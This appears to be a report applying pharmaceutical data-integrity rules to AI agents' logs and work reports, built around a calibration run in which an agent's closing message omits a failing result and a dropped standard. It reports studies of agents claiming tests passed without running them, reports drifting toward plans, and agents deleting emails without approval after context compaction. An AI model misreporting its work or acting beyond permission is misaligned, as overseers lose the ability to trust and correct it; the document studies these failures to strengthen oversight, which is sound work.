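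In the calibration run, the analyst could truthfully sign as the person responsible for the task, but signing as the reviewer would be misleading if the analyst had read only the agent's closing message, which leaves out the failing result.

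## Can a person read the record and find it again?

To sign honestly as the reviewer of the calibration run, the analyst would have to open the session file. The file is plain text, so the analyst could read it, but would still have to find three scripts among many lines of metadata, see that the third repeated the first without one standard, and notice that the result had changed from a fail to a pass.

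### Words and sequence

The written definitions of "legible" require less than this. MHRA's is "legible and permanent". McDowall (2015), in *MHRA GMP Data Integrity Definitions and Guidance for Industry*, slides on the regulator's earlier guidance, asks only whether someone can read the data file or the written entries. He puts the order of events under "consistent", meaning that the steps of an analysis follow from one another and have time stamps in the expected sequence. An inspector needs records to be both legible and consistent, because someone who can read every word but can't tell what happened first can't reconstruct the work.

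The order of events in an action log is fairly easy to follow when one agent does all the work, because every line has a time and a pointer to the line before it. The order is harder to follow when several agents share a job. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so anyone following a request from one agent to the next has to join the logs.

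The FDA expects companies to review audit trails as well as keep them. *Review of Audit Trails*, an article for quality staff, quotes an FDA answer that requires a company's quality unit to review and approve the audit trail along with production and control records. According to the law firm Sidley, if a regulation sets a time for reviewing the data, such as before the company releases a batch, the company must review the audit trail by then too. Otherwise the manufacturer can decide how often to review it according to risk. The FDA's examples of records that fall under this risk-based schedule include instrument communication logs.

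An agent's log mixes the two kinds. The 4.62 is a test result that someone should see before release, while the lines around it about loading files are closer to an instrument's communication log. MHRA says that the review need not cover every log-on or keystroke. It also accepts an "exception report", a validated search tool that finds predetermined kinds of abnormal data or actions. A company could write an exception report for agent logs that flags every failed command and every result that a later result replaced. Searching for a dropped standard would be harder, because the agent writes a new script each time and there are many ways to leave out a row.

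### The length of a complete log

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, collected 45 coding-agent sessions containing 102,233 raw records, including 20,577 tool executions. That is about 2,270 records per session. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each record would need more than three hours for one session, and five seconds is too short to check a calculation.

The work report takes a minute to read, but it covers only a fraction of the agent's actions. Similarly, contract laboratories often send their clients a summary of the results. The regulator MHRA warns that such summaries may leave out critical supporting data and metadata, and it tells clients to evaluate a laboratory's data controls before using its summaries. The equivalent for agents would be to examine how the harness keeps its log, and to sample some logs, before relying on any of the reports.

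### What people notice when they check

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests of people reading agent records. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows the user its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

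In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Nine of the twelve complained that the trace was too long, too repetitive or badly organised. Another participant believed a statement in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. Prose descriptions of an agent's actions can be wrong, which is a reason to prefer the tool's own output.

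The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. The checklist was the slowest to use. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable.

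In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary trace with a version that linked the checklist to highlighted passages in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
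| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The better display did not help participants catch more errors. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. With the better display, they were also more confident when they were wrong. With twelve participants the estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero. Many participants also redid the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two versions. A busy reviewer would probably do less of this checking.

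Two other studies found larger gains. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent's trace contained, and their accuracy rose from 80% with the agent's standard dashboard to 93% with a new interface. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) gave 20 people multiple-choice questions on ten traces from coding sessions and reports that a visual trace made them faster and more accurate than the coding agent's own logs did. In both studies the researchers wrote the questions, so the participants knew what to look for. The aquarium participants had no question pointing them to the source of the youth price, and the analyst would have none pointing to the 6 µg/mL standard.

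Outside experiments, people often don't open the log at all. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who looked at logs or reasoning "eyeballed" them. The developers put more effort into checking the finished code, and one read every line. Several assumed that the agent's plan accurately described what it had done, or that passing tests proved the code was correct. Relying on the plan looks risky, because agents' early task lists matched their later plans poorly in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers skipped monitoring because they gave their agents small, simple tasks, so it is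 unclear what they would do with a job that ran for hours.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Three of the four read Cline's plan carefully. Once Cline began working and text filled the screen, two looked away, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. In a survey immediately afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. The sample was tiny and the study used only one easy task. An engineer might reasonably not care about the number of functions if the spreadsheet is right, but a reviewer who signs for the method would have to.

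### Reports that point back to the log

The usual answer is to link each sentence in the report to the log entry that supports it, so the reader can start with the report and open the log wherever something looks doubtful. One of the twelve researchers and engineers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) had asked a coding agent for something similar, a display of its session history with clickable decision points.

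The system by Vineis and colleagues links claims about an agent's work to its log. It first splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step of the log, a language model proposes which requirements the agent was treating as settled and on what evidence, with a pointer to the log for each claim. Ordinary code then rejects claims without valid support, and a requirement with no pointer stays open. The system also separates evidence returned by a tool from the agent's own statements. In the calibration run, the figure of 4.97 would point to the script's output. If the agent claimed that someone had prepared the 6 µg/mL standard wrongly, the report would mark that claim as supported only by the agent's own statements.

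Human and automated raters judged this system's explanations more faithful and more complete than those of a model simply told to explain the log, but these ratings do not show whether ordinary readers would follow the pointers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues have the best evidence on that, and it is mixed. In their third study, all twelve participants used the highlighted annotations and consulted the text trace, which only half of the participants in the second study had consulted. Most ignored the short summary with underlined citations, the closest thing in the study to an ordinary linked report. In the second study, some participants did not open every screenshot when a claim had several, and some accepted a wrong answer partly because supporting evidence was displayed.

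Links also don't show the reader what a report omits. One participant objected that an agent's citations make the reader follow the agent's path. Every sentence in the calibration report could link correctly to the third script's output without leading the analyst to 4.62. To expose that omission, the report would have to account for every result in the log as well as support its own sentences. The structured report that Vineis and colleagues generate comes closer because it covers every step, which also makes it longer.

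### Keeping the log for long enough

"Enduring" and "available" concern the record after the work is done. McDowall's examples of records that fail to endure are the backs of envelopes, cigarette packets and Post-it notes. The World Health Organization's *Guideline on data integrity* applies both qualities throughout "the defined retention period". For most American batch records, section 211.180 sets that period at at least one year after the batch expires. If the drug in the calibration run had a shelf life of three years, the company would have to keep the test record for at least four years.

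Software engineers tend to keep logs for shorter periods. The AWS guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. An agent's session file could fall into any of these groups, and if an engineer classifies it as a debugging log, it will be deleted within two weeks. The laboratory therefore has to classify the file as a compliance record before the first run and set the retention period itself instead of accepting the agent's default.

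A laboratory also has to check what the log contains. Many monitoring tools use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, which has conventions for generative AI. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* explains that each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a "span", or timed step, and that the number of tokens and the duration become metrics. Times and metrics could show that the first calibration script ran for one second, but not that it printed 4.62, unless the software also stored the tool's output. Companies have reasons to limit what they store, and AWS recommends removing personal information before a log reaches storage. A laboratory can test whether its log keeps outputs by running a calibration with a known answer and searching the stored trace for the number.

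Inspectors also have to be able to read the file when they ask for it. MHRA wants electronic data in human-readable form and archives that stay readable for the whole retention period. If the original software is no longer supported, the company might keep a working copy in a virtual machine or move the data to another format. Plain-text session files should be easier to keep readable than most instrument data, but a laboratory could store the encrypted reasoning inside them safely for four years and never be able to show it to an inspector in readable form.

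Finally, an inspector in 2030 would have to find the right file starting from the 4.97 in the laboratory's database, where nothing links the result to the session. If the analyst used the agent a dozen times that day, the inspector would have to search a dozen files. Storing the session's identifier beside the result would prevent this.

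## Was the record made during the work or reconstructed afterwards?

Every line in the session file has a timestamp, including the agent's closing report. The harness saved that report as promptly as it saved the scripts' output, but the output is the first record of a result, while the report describes work the agent had already finished. Laboratories must keep contemporaneous records because accounts written afterwards are less reliable than entries made during the work.

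### The rule and the scribe

The FDA has explained how to document work in software as it happens. A chromatography system, which separates a sample into its components and measures them, should save its data after every injection or processing step, including failed ones, rather than only at the end of a set of injections. A laboratory database can save each entry automatically, which the FDA compares to writing in indelible ink on a paper batch record. The company can also require staff to enter data as soon as they generate it.

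Claude Code writes its session file line by line, which fits this guidance, but the scripts an agent writes may not record their results that way. If a script runs 40 tests and prints one table at the end, the harness has only one result to log, and a crash at test 39 could leave no results. To avoid this, the agent would have to print or save each result as it came.

MHRA tells companies to keep official records where the work happens and to give staff enough time to fill them in, so that nobody jots a reading on a spare sheet and copies it up later. One reason is that people who write up their work later rely on memory and on how they know the work was supposed to go. Suppose a procedure calls for 30 minutes of incubation and a technician takes the plate out after 37. The technician would read 37 off the timer at the bench but, having done the procedure a hundred times, might well write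 30 if filling in the record at the end of the day. A reviewer would have no reason to question the entry, because it agrees with the procedure.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a more general version of this point in 1987. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise her argument, people draw on plans but are not controlled by them, and they seem to have followed a plan largely because of the account they give afterwards.

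Regulators make an exception for scribes, who may record another person's work but must still write during it. MHRA's *GMP Data Integrity Definitions and Guidance for Industry* (2015), since withdrawn, called the use of scribes "exceptional". The 2018 guidance accepts scribes if the company can justify them, for example when the person doing the work cannot write in the language of the record, and calls for an approved procedure that lists the activities it covers.

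A harness that logs an agent's tool calls meets the timing condition for a scribe. The orchestrator in the Chinese materials laboratory did not meet it, because it wrote its record from session logs after the steps had taken place.

### A plan, a log and a report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether agents' reports drift in the way Suchman described. They used 5,851 sessions from 205 projects in SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents that has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. The developers chose to install a tool that stores each session's transcript and links it to the resulting code, and Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) caution in *SWE-chat* that these early adopters may not be typical.

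For each session, the researchers treated the agent's last message as its report. They took the plan from the agent's task list and from statements such as "I'll read the config". A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the prose into planned steps and claims. The researchers then reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising work (such as task lists and subagents), and other.

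To illustrate the measures, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit a program and run the tests. It reads two files, edits the program, reads a third file and edits the program again, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it updated the program and ran the tests. The plan *P* is read, write, execute. The log *L* is read, read, write, read, write. The report *R* is write, execute. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.

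| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission (share of the log that the report leaves out) | 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ length of *L*) | 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 |
| Divergence (share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in order) | 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) ÷ length of *P* | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |
| Repair (whether the report is closer to the plan or to the log) | LCS(*R*, *P*) ÷ length of *R* − LCS(*R*, *L*) ÷ length of *R* | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.50 |

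Repair ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the report is closer to the plan. It is positive here because the report mentions a test run that the agent planned but never did.

### How much the reports left out

In the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and a log, the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions (an average omission of 0.906). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. The average was 0.202, from which they conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log, though they did not test human readers.

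A short report has to leave out most actions, though. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. Length also limits F1, since four claims that all matched would score only 0.13. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. A laboratory's final report also leaves out most individual weighings, and inspectors accept this if the results reflect them. The omission score counts a directory listing the same as a failed test, so it does not show whether a report left out anything important.

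Another problem, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not discuss, is that they compared only the agent's last reply with the log of the whole session. Anything the agent reported in an earlier reply counts as omitted unless the last one repeats it. The current release of SWE-chat averages nearly 13 user prompts per session (more than 229,000 in total), and the agent normally replies to each one. Comparing each reply with the work done since the previous prompt would probably give a figure above 9.4%.

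### How far the reports drifted

The repair results bear more directly on the contemporaneity rule. On average, agents never carried out 27.7% of the steps they had planned, and divergence averaged 0.357 over 2,646 sessions. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so it was not a sign of poor work. Someone who learns more about a problem should change the plan, and the record only needs to show that it changed.

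In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair was exactly zero, and repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions. Reports therefore did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence (Spearman correlation 0.55). Reports tended to resemble the log when agents followed their plans, and the original plan when agents largely abandoned it.

Part of this correlation comes from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order, so the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, and repair cannot be above zero. The more steps the agent abandons, the higher repair can go, so some correlation would probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, which barely changed the result, but this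 does not remove the correlation that the formulas create. Repeating the calculation with reports from unrelated sessions would show how much of the 0.55 is real drift.

They also caution that the result concerns the order and type of actions a report implies, and does not show that the reported outcomes are false or that the agent intended to mislead. They do not know the cause, but suggest that training may favour coherent stories or that agents may rely on the plan when summarising.

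### Claims without an action behind them

The examples that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand are easier to interpret. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the log showed only reads and commands that searched the text of the test files, with no test runs. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), when it had only inspected an existing automated check and read some files. In a third, the agent claimed to have uploaded its changes, but the log ended with a command that lists unsaved changes. Other claims were correct, including one about a review comment that the agent had posted.

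Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say each unsupported claim describes a state that the agent may have believed it had reached, but is worded as if the agent had observed that state. They do not call the claims fabrications. The technician's 30 minutes is a similar error. A coding task is expected to end with passing tests, and the report records that expected result instead of an observed one.

They also tried to count such claims automatically. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and a person also judged a sample of 99 without seeing the model's verdicts. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the person for 36%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185, so they drew no conclusion from the rate of false claims the model found. The same model helped match claims to actions for the omission score. Since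 it mostly erred in the agent's favour, it probably made the reports look more complete than they were. A separate check on plan extraction passed, with an F1 of 0.814 against a preset threshold of 0.75.

The study is also limited to coding sessions, most of them from one harness. The repair results exclude sessions where the agent never stated a plan. Claude Haiku 4.5, which analysed the agents' text, is from the same family as most of those agents. A laboratory should treat 0.55 as a reason to check its own agents' reports against their logs, not as an estimate of how far they drift.

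### From contemporaneous to reconstructed

The table orders agent records by how close they are to the work, based on when the author writes each one and what the author can still see at that point.

| Record | Time of writing | Source of the text | Laboratory equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | As each tool call runs | The call and the tool's own output | A balance printing a weight |
| Working notes | During the task, when the agent chooses | Whatever the agent has in its context | Selective notes at the bench |
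| Compaction summary | When the context is nearly full | A long stretch of earlier work, often including a previous summary | Copying up a stack of notes and working from the copy |
| Work report | After the last tool call | The context that remains, including any summary | A write-up at the end of the day |

Working notes can fall almost anywhere on this scale. A note the agent saves straight after a result is contemporaneous, but one it saves at the end of the session is a reconstruction. A task list written at the start records only what the agent intended to do. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes a design in which the agent annotates its history as it works, so the harness does not have to summarise everything at once when space runs out.

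It is debatable whether an agent's work report counts as contemporaneous. A technician who writes up the work at the end of the day relies on memory, but an agent that still has room in its context can see the text of every tool call and result as it writes. The reason for the contemporaneity rule, that writers forget, would then apply less strongly. However, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), models can fail to use relevant information in the middle of a long prompt. In long sessions, compaction also removes much of the earlier text from the agent's view.

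### What compaction loses

Harnesses usually compact an agent's context when it reaches 90 to 95% of the context limit. The summary is 90 to 99% shorter than the text it replaces, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and the model may keep different details if it summarises the same work twice.

Compaction resembles copying up notes from scrap paper, which the FDA forbids if the laboratory then throws the paper away. Claude Code keeps the equivalent of the scrap paper in its session file. But *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model cannot use information discarded by compaction in later steps unless the agent looks it up again. The report at the end of a long session therefore partly summarizes an earlier summary.

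According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression first discards specific values and exceptions to general rules. In the calibration run, it could discard the failing result and the missing standard. A summary can also keep a conclusion without its evidence. In an example from *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent decides that one function is making a test fail, and the summary records only that it has found the root cause. If the fix doesn't work, the agent can no longer see which observations led to that conclusion.

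Summaries can also add errors, such as changing "not checked" to "verified". *Slipstream* (2026) describes a case where a summary turned a small, targeted fix into an instruction to remove every use of a function, and the agent made changes that the user had not requested. In another case, the summary dropped the correct candidate from a list of three, and the agent gave a wrong answer. The agent's later behaviour can't be used to check for such errors, because every later step starts from the faulty summary.

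Compaction also drops instructions about how to do the work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given before compaction in 44 SWE-chat sessions. The next summary dropped 19% of them, including 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Language models extracted and judged the instructions, and the overall loss was 24.5% with a judge from a different model family.

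The losses grow as a session goes on, because each new summary draws on the last one. In a second test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73. Newer models may do better, though Salle and colleagues could not establish this.

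An agent's instructions about how to work are the equivalent of a laboratory's written procedure. An agent might start with an instruction to get approval before excluding any data point, then lose that instruction when its context is first compacted. It could then exclude a point without approval and omit the deviation from its report, because nothing left in its context would show that approval was required.

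Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what agents do after such a loss. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when the user's next message only asked it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. The summary had left out the instruction to wait in 28 of those 30 sessions. Repeating that instruction after compaction cut the number to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed an instruction it could see.

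In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average, far fewer than the 81% that Salle and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller, openly available models and inserted the instructions into long texts, many stitched together from unrelated conversations. The SWE-chat figure is probably a better guide to ordinary coding sessions. As a fix, Wang and colleagues tested a separate program that extracts the user's instructions and attaches them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them.

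In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the summary contained at least one such error in 92.5% of the runs that failed early after compaction and 85.8% of the runs that used up their budget. These figures cover only failed runs, so they do not show that the errors caused the failures. Among the failed runs, agents were more likely to repeat work when the summary had left out something critical. If the same test appears twice in a log, the agent may therefore have rerun it because the first result was lost, not to get a better one.

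An agent could avoid some of these problems by rereading the log before it writes its report. Salle and colleagues tried something similar. Before each compaction, they saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. Task scores did not improve, but the researchers did not measure whether the agents' reports became more accurate.

### What a time stamp proves

If nobody has altered the file, a time stamp shows when the software saved a piece of text, but not when anyone observed the fact it describes. Regulators faced this problem before AI agents. MHRA's 2015 guidance explained that a computer system might add the user's name, the date and the time to the audit trail only when the user presses a save button. An operator could add three materials to a vessel over half an hour and save the entries together, and the audit trail would give one time for all three. MHRA therefore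 asked companies to design their systems so that users record each critical step separately.

A single time stamp covers everything in an agent's report. If a report saved at 14:32 says that the agent ran the tests after each change, the time stamp confirms only that the sentence existed at 14:32, not that any test ran. Times that the agent writes in its own notes are even weaker evidence, because a language model has no clock of its own. They are reliable only if they came from the harness or from a command that read the computer's clock.

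The action log is better evidence, but its times also need to be read carefully. When a script opens a file of instrument readings, the log records when the script opened it. The instrument may have taken the readings a day earlier, and only its own file would show that. The same problem occurred on a larger scale when old results were imported into the Chinese materials laboratory's notebook, because the audit trail recorded when the results were copied, not when the experiments were done.

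A laboratory can deal with this by storing the times of both the observation and the entry with each result, and by linking the result to the log line or instrument file the observation came from. The clocks also have to agree. MHRA asks for controlled or synchronised clocks and a stated time zone where companies use data across several sites. An agent may run on a rented server set to a different time zone from the instrument's, and if the time zones aren't recorded, its analysis could appear to come before the measurement.

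## Does the reader get the original data or a paraphrase?

The analyst in the calibration run sees only the agent's account of the result, not the script output or instrument readings behind it. Laboratories routinely use second-hand records, such as photocopies and retyped tables, and regulators have rules for when one can replace the original.

### Originals, printouts and true copies

MHRA counts the first capture of the information, and all later data needed to reconstruct the work, as part of the original record. If a balance prints a weight and stores nothing, the printed slip is the original.

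Both regulators distinguish static records from dynamic ones. A static record is fixed, like a printed page or an image, while a dynamic record lets the reader work with its contents. The usual example of a dynamic record is a chromatogram, a graph with a peak for each component of a sample. The area of a peak gives the amount of that component, and the area depends on where the analyst draws the baseline under the peak. In the electronic file, a reviewer can zoom in on the baseline, move it and see how the area changes, whereas a printout shows only the baseline the analyst chose.

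The FDA therefore does not let a company keep a printout in place of a file that someone could reprocess. In its example, a printout of an infrared spectrum may also omit a contaminant if it does not show the whole spectrum. The FDA also treats a spreadsheet as dynamic if the user can change the formulas or entries that produce a test result.

MHRA lets a true copy replace the original, even in a different file format, as long as it keeps the same information, metadata and audit trail. The FDA adds that a copy must preserve the static or dynamic nature of the original, so a reviewer must still be able to reprocess a true copy of a chromatography file.

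Someone also has to verify the copy. Either a person compares it with the original and adds a dated signature, or the company validates the copying process by testing in advance that it copies records reliably. Sacks and FDA colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations*, give scanning and printing as examples of such processes and say that a copy should include the date and time of copying. If a person retypes data, MHRA wants a second person or a validated system to check the result.

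### Which agent records qualify

Full tool output best qualifies as an original record. In the calibration run, the log entry containing 4.62 is the first capture of that result and the only surviving one, because the third script overwrote results.csv. The entry is an original record of the calculation but not of the measurement, because the instrument had already saved the readings in its own file.

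The log entry is also static, so a reviewer can read 4.62 in it but can't change the fit. By analogy with the FDA's spreadsheet, the laboratory should keep the working calculation as well, meaning the readings, the scripts and the version of the curve-fitting library. A reviewer could then put the 6 µg/mL standard back and see the result fall from 4.97 to 4.62.

When the agent opens a data file, the log may store the file's text. That text could be a true copy if the laboratory had validated the harness's logging, but the log usually contains only the numbers. The instrument's identity, acquisition settings and audit trail are often stored elsewhere.

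Harnesses often cut a command's output short because long outputs fill the model's context. The shortened output cannot be a true copy, because it is missing information. If a script prints 500 lines and the log stores only the beginning and end, a warning on line 250 is lost, just as a printout of part of a spectrum can leave out a contaminant. If the full output was not stored elsewhere, the laboratory has an incomplete original.

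The agent can also cut the output itself, for example with a command that shows only the last ten lines. The log then accurately records a partial result, and a reviewer would have to notice the cut in the command. A laboratory can avoid both problems by having each script save its full output to a file and print the file's digital fingerprint, which anyone could later use to check that the file had not changed.

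In its work report, the agent paraphrases the script's output, except for the numbers. The figure 4.97 is a transcription, which a person or a simple program can check against the output. "Calibration complete" describes a fit that used only four of the five standards, and a reader could not learn that from the phrase. Even if the agent read the output correctly, nobody could honestly sign the phrase as a true copy, because it does not contain the same information.

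Validation would not solve this either. The guidance quoted by the FDA defines a validated process as one that consistently produces results meeting criteria set in advance. A language model may describe the same output differently each time and mention different details. A laboratory could make exact reproduction the criterion and test a model against it, but an ordinary copy command would do the same job with less computation.

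The report is still an original record of what the agent told the analyst, but it can't replace the evidence for the result. MHRA includes reports in its definition of data, and an investigator would want to read the message if the analyst released the batch because of it.

An agent's words might be the first record of an observation in one case, when nothing else captures it. The FDA's definition of raw data for GLP studies, reproduced in a glossary from PDA, an association for drug-manufacturing professionals, includes dictated observations, because a spoken remark may be the only record of what someone saw. Similarly, if an agent looks at a live camera image of a petri dish and writes "37 colonies", and no software saves the image, those words are the original record of the count. For observations that people make by eye, MHRA tells companies to consider a second check at the time or another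 way of capturing the result, and saving the image is the obvious choice here.

A summary of hidden reasoning is the weakest of these records. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the raw reasoning, so the laboratory cannot verify the summary as a copy. MHRA describes a similar problem with MRI scans in clinical trials. It says that if the company running the trial does not control the scanner and the operator can supply only summary statistics, the company should document the risks and how it has addressed them. A laboratory could treat reasoning summaries the same way. It could also instruct the agent to write down its reason for excluding any data point before doing so, which would at least put an original statement of the reason in the log.

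| Text | Could it be an original? | Could it be a true copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full tool output | Yes, of a result that the tool produced | Yes, of a file that the tool read, if the laboratory validated the logging and the metadata came too |
| Output cut short | Only an incomplete one | No |
| Agent's restatement | Only of what the agent told the reader, or of an observation that nothing else captured | No, although a checked figure within it can be an accurate transcription |
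| Summary of hidden reasoning | Only of the summary itself | No, because the laboratory cannot see the original |

### Where the numbers in a notebook came from

People also separate numbers from their sources. Penkov and Shen traced eight studies in their materials laboratory's notebook from the sample to the stored result. The notebook files each sample under the process that made it and each measurement under its sample. Staff attach instrument files to these entries and type results into a table of values. At the time, the table's rows had no field for the file a number came from.

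People recorded six of the studies, and language-model agents recorded the other two. For each stored value, Penkov and Shen ran the notebook's file readers (small programs that extract key figures from instrument files) on the files attached to the same study and checked whether any reader returned the same number.

| Studies | Recorded by | Stored values | Same as the reader's figure | Different | No counterpart |
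|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on coatings, etching and wear | People | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Three on X-ray optics | People | 14 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| One ruthenium-carbon coating | Experimental agent | 14 settings, no results | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| One cobalt-carbon coating | Orchestrator | None | None | None | None |

Half of the 26 hand-entered values matched a file. The nine without a counterpart may still be correct. For example, the software that read surface-profile files returned only the total height range, so no film thickness could have matched it. Such software can also have bugs, and a match shows only that the notebook agrees with the file, not that the measurement was good.

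The four that differed are harder to explain. In one study, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 GPa, but the reader returned 8.97 GPa from the same stored file. The file or the reader might have changed, or the person might have averaged a different set of measurements. Nobody could tell which from the notebook, because it did not record the reader's version and had no digital fingerprint for 62% of its files. Elsewhere, somebody had entered a coating thickness of 319.4 metres, and somebody had attached two screenshots in place of the raw X-ray scan, clearly replacing a dynamic record with a static one.

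The agents had the opposite problem. Beside every number they reported in the text, they wrote the source file's name and the identifiers of the job and the accepted curve fit. Penkov and Shen checked four of these numbers against the fit files, and all four matched. But neither agent put any results in the table of values, even though the orchestrator created 79 entries and attached 397 files. A person could trace the agents' numbers by reading the text, unlike the numbers that people had typed. Software could not, because it would have to find the numbers and file names in prose.

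Two agent-recorded studies are too few to show how agents generally keep notebooks, and the wider sample is also small. Penkov designed the notebook, his company develops it, and he uses it in his own research, so he had an interest in both the problem and the solution. He and Shen fixed their rules for choosing studies before they looked at the records, which left them less room to pick convenient cases.

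### Attaching each number to its source

In the redesigned notebook, each stored value has a label for where it came from. "Reader" means that a file reader extracted the value, which is stored with a link to the source file and the reader's version. "Derived" means that the notebook's server calculated it, "Manual" means that a person typed it, and "Unknown" means that nobody gave a source. If someone edits a Reader value, the label changes to Manual. An agent can still enter a number without a source, but the label shows that the source is missing.

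An automatic check later reruns the reader on the stored file. It flags the value if the number or the reader's version has changed, or if the file is missing. Penkov and Shen call such changes drift.

Some results also depend on a choice the analyst makes on screen. To measure a coating's thickness from a surface map, the analyst marks one rectangle on the coating and another on the bare surface, and the software compares their heights. On one sample, different placements gave thicknesses from 230 to 770 nanometres. The notebook therefore stores the rectangles with the measured thickness, and the check reuses them. The record stays dynamic because a reviewer can repeat the choice or try another.

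For results that combine several files, the server applies a formula that the laboratory has registered in advance. The wear rate of a coating is

*K* = *A* ÷ (2*FN*),

where *A* is the average cross-section of the worn track, *F* is the force on the sliding tip and *N* is the number of back-and-forth cycles. The volume worn away is *A* times the length of the track, and the distance slid is 2*N* times that length, so the length cancels. With an average *A* of 0.00598 mm², a force of 9.81 N and 1,000 cycles, *K* is 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimetre. The notebook stores the formula's version and the identifier of every input, so an agent cannot simply type in an answer and label it as derived.

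Agents tested the design by recording two studies in empty notebooks, storing 22 values for the coating study and 24 for a study of friction and wear. The check found no drift in any of the 46 values, as expected soon after entry, because the same reader applied to the same file should return the same number. A separate script provides stronger evidence, because it recalculated the values from the raw files without the readers and closely reproduced 44 of them. The other two, a friction coefficient and a thickness from automatically chosen regions, differed by up to 4% and 10% because the script chose the regions with a simpler method.

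The agents were also following written instructions that required every value to come from a reader or a formula. The trial shows that they can use the design when told to, but not how often they would use it in ordinary work. Penkov and Shen have not yet tested the design over months of routine use, when readers will change and staff will be in a hurry.

A link to a file, like a link in a work report, would not have exposed the missing standard in the calibration run, because a Reader value of 4.97 could point to results.csv and pass every later check. With a Derived value, the record would list the four standards used in the result, provided the laboratory had registered the calibration formula and stored all five standards as separate values. A reviewer could then ask about the fifth.

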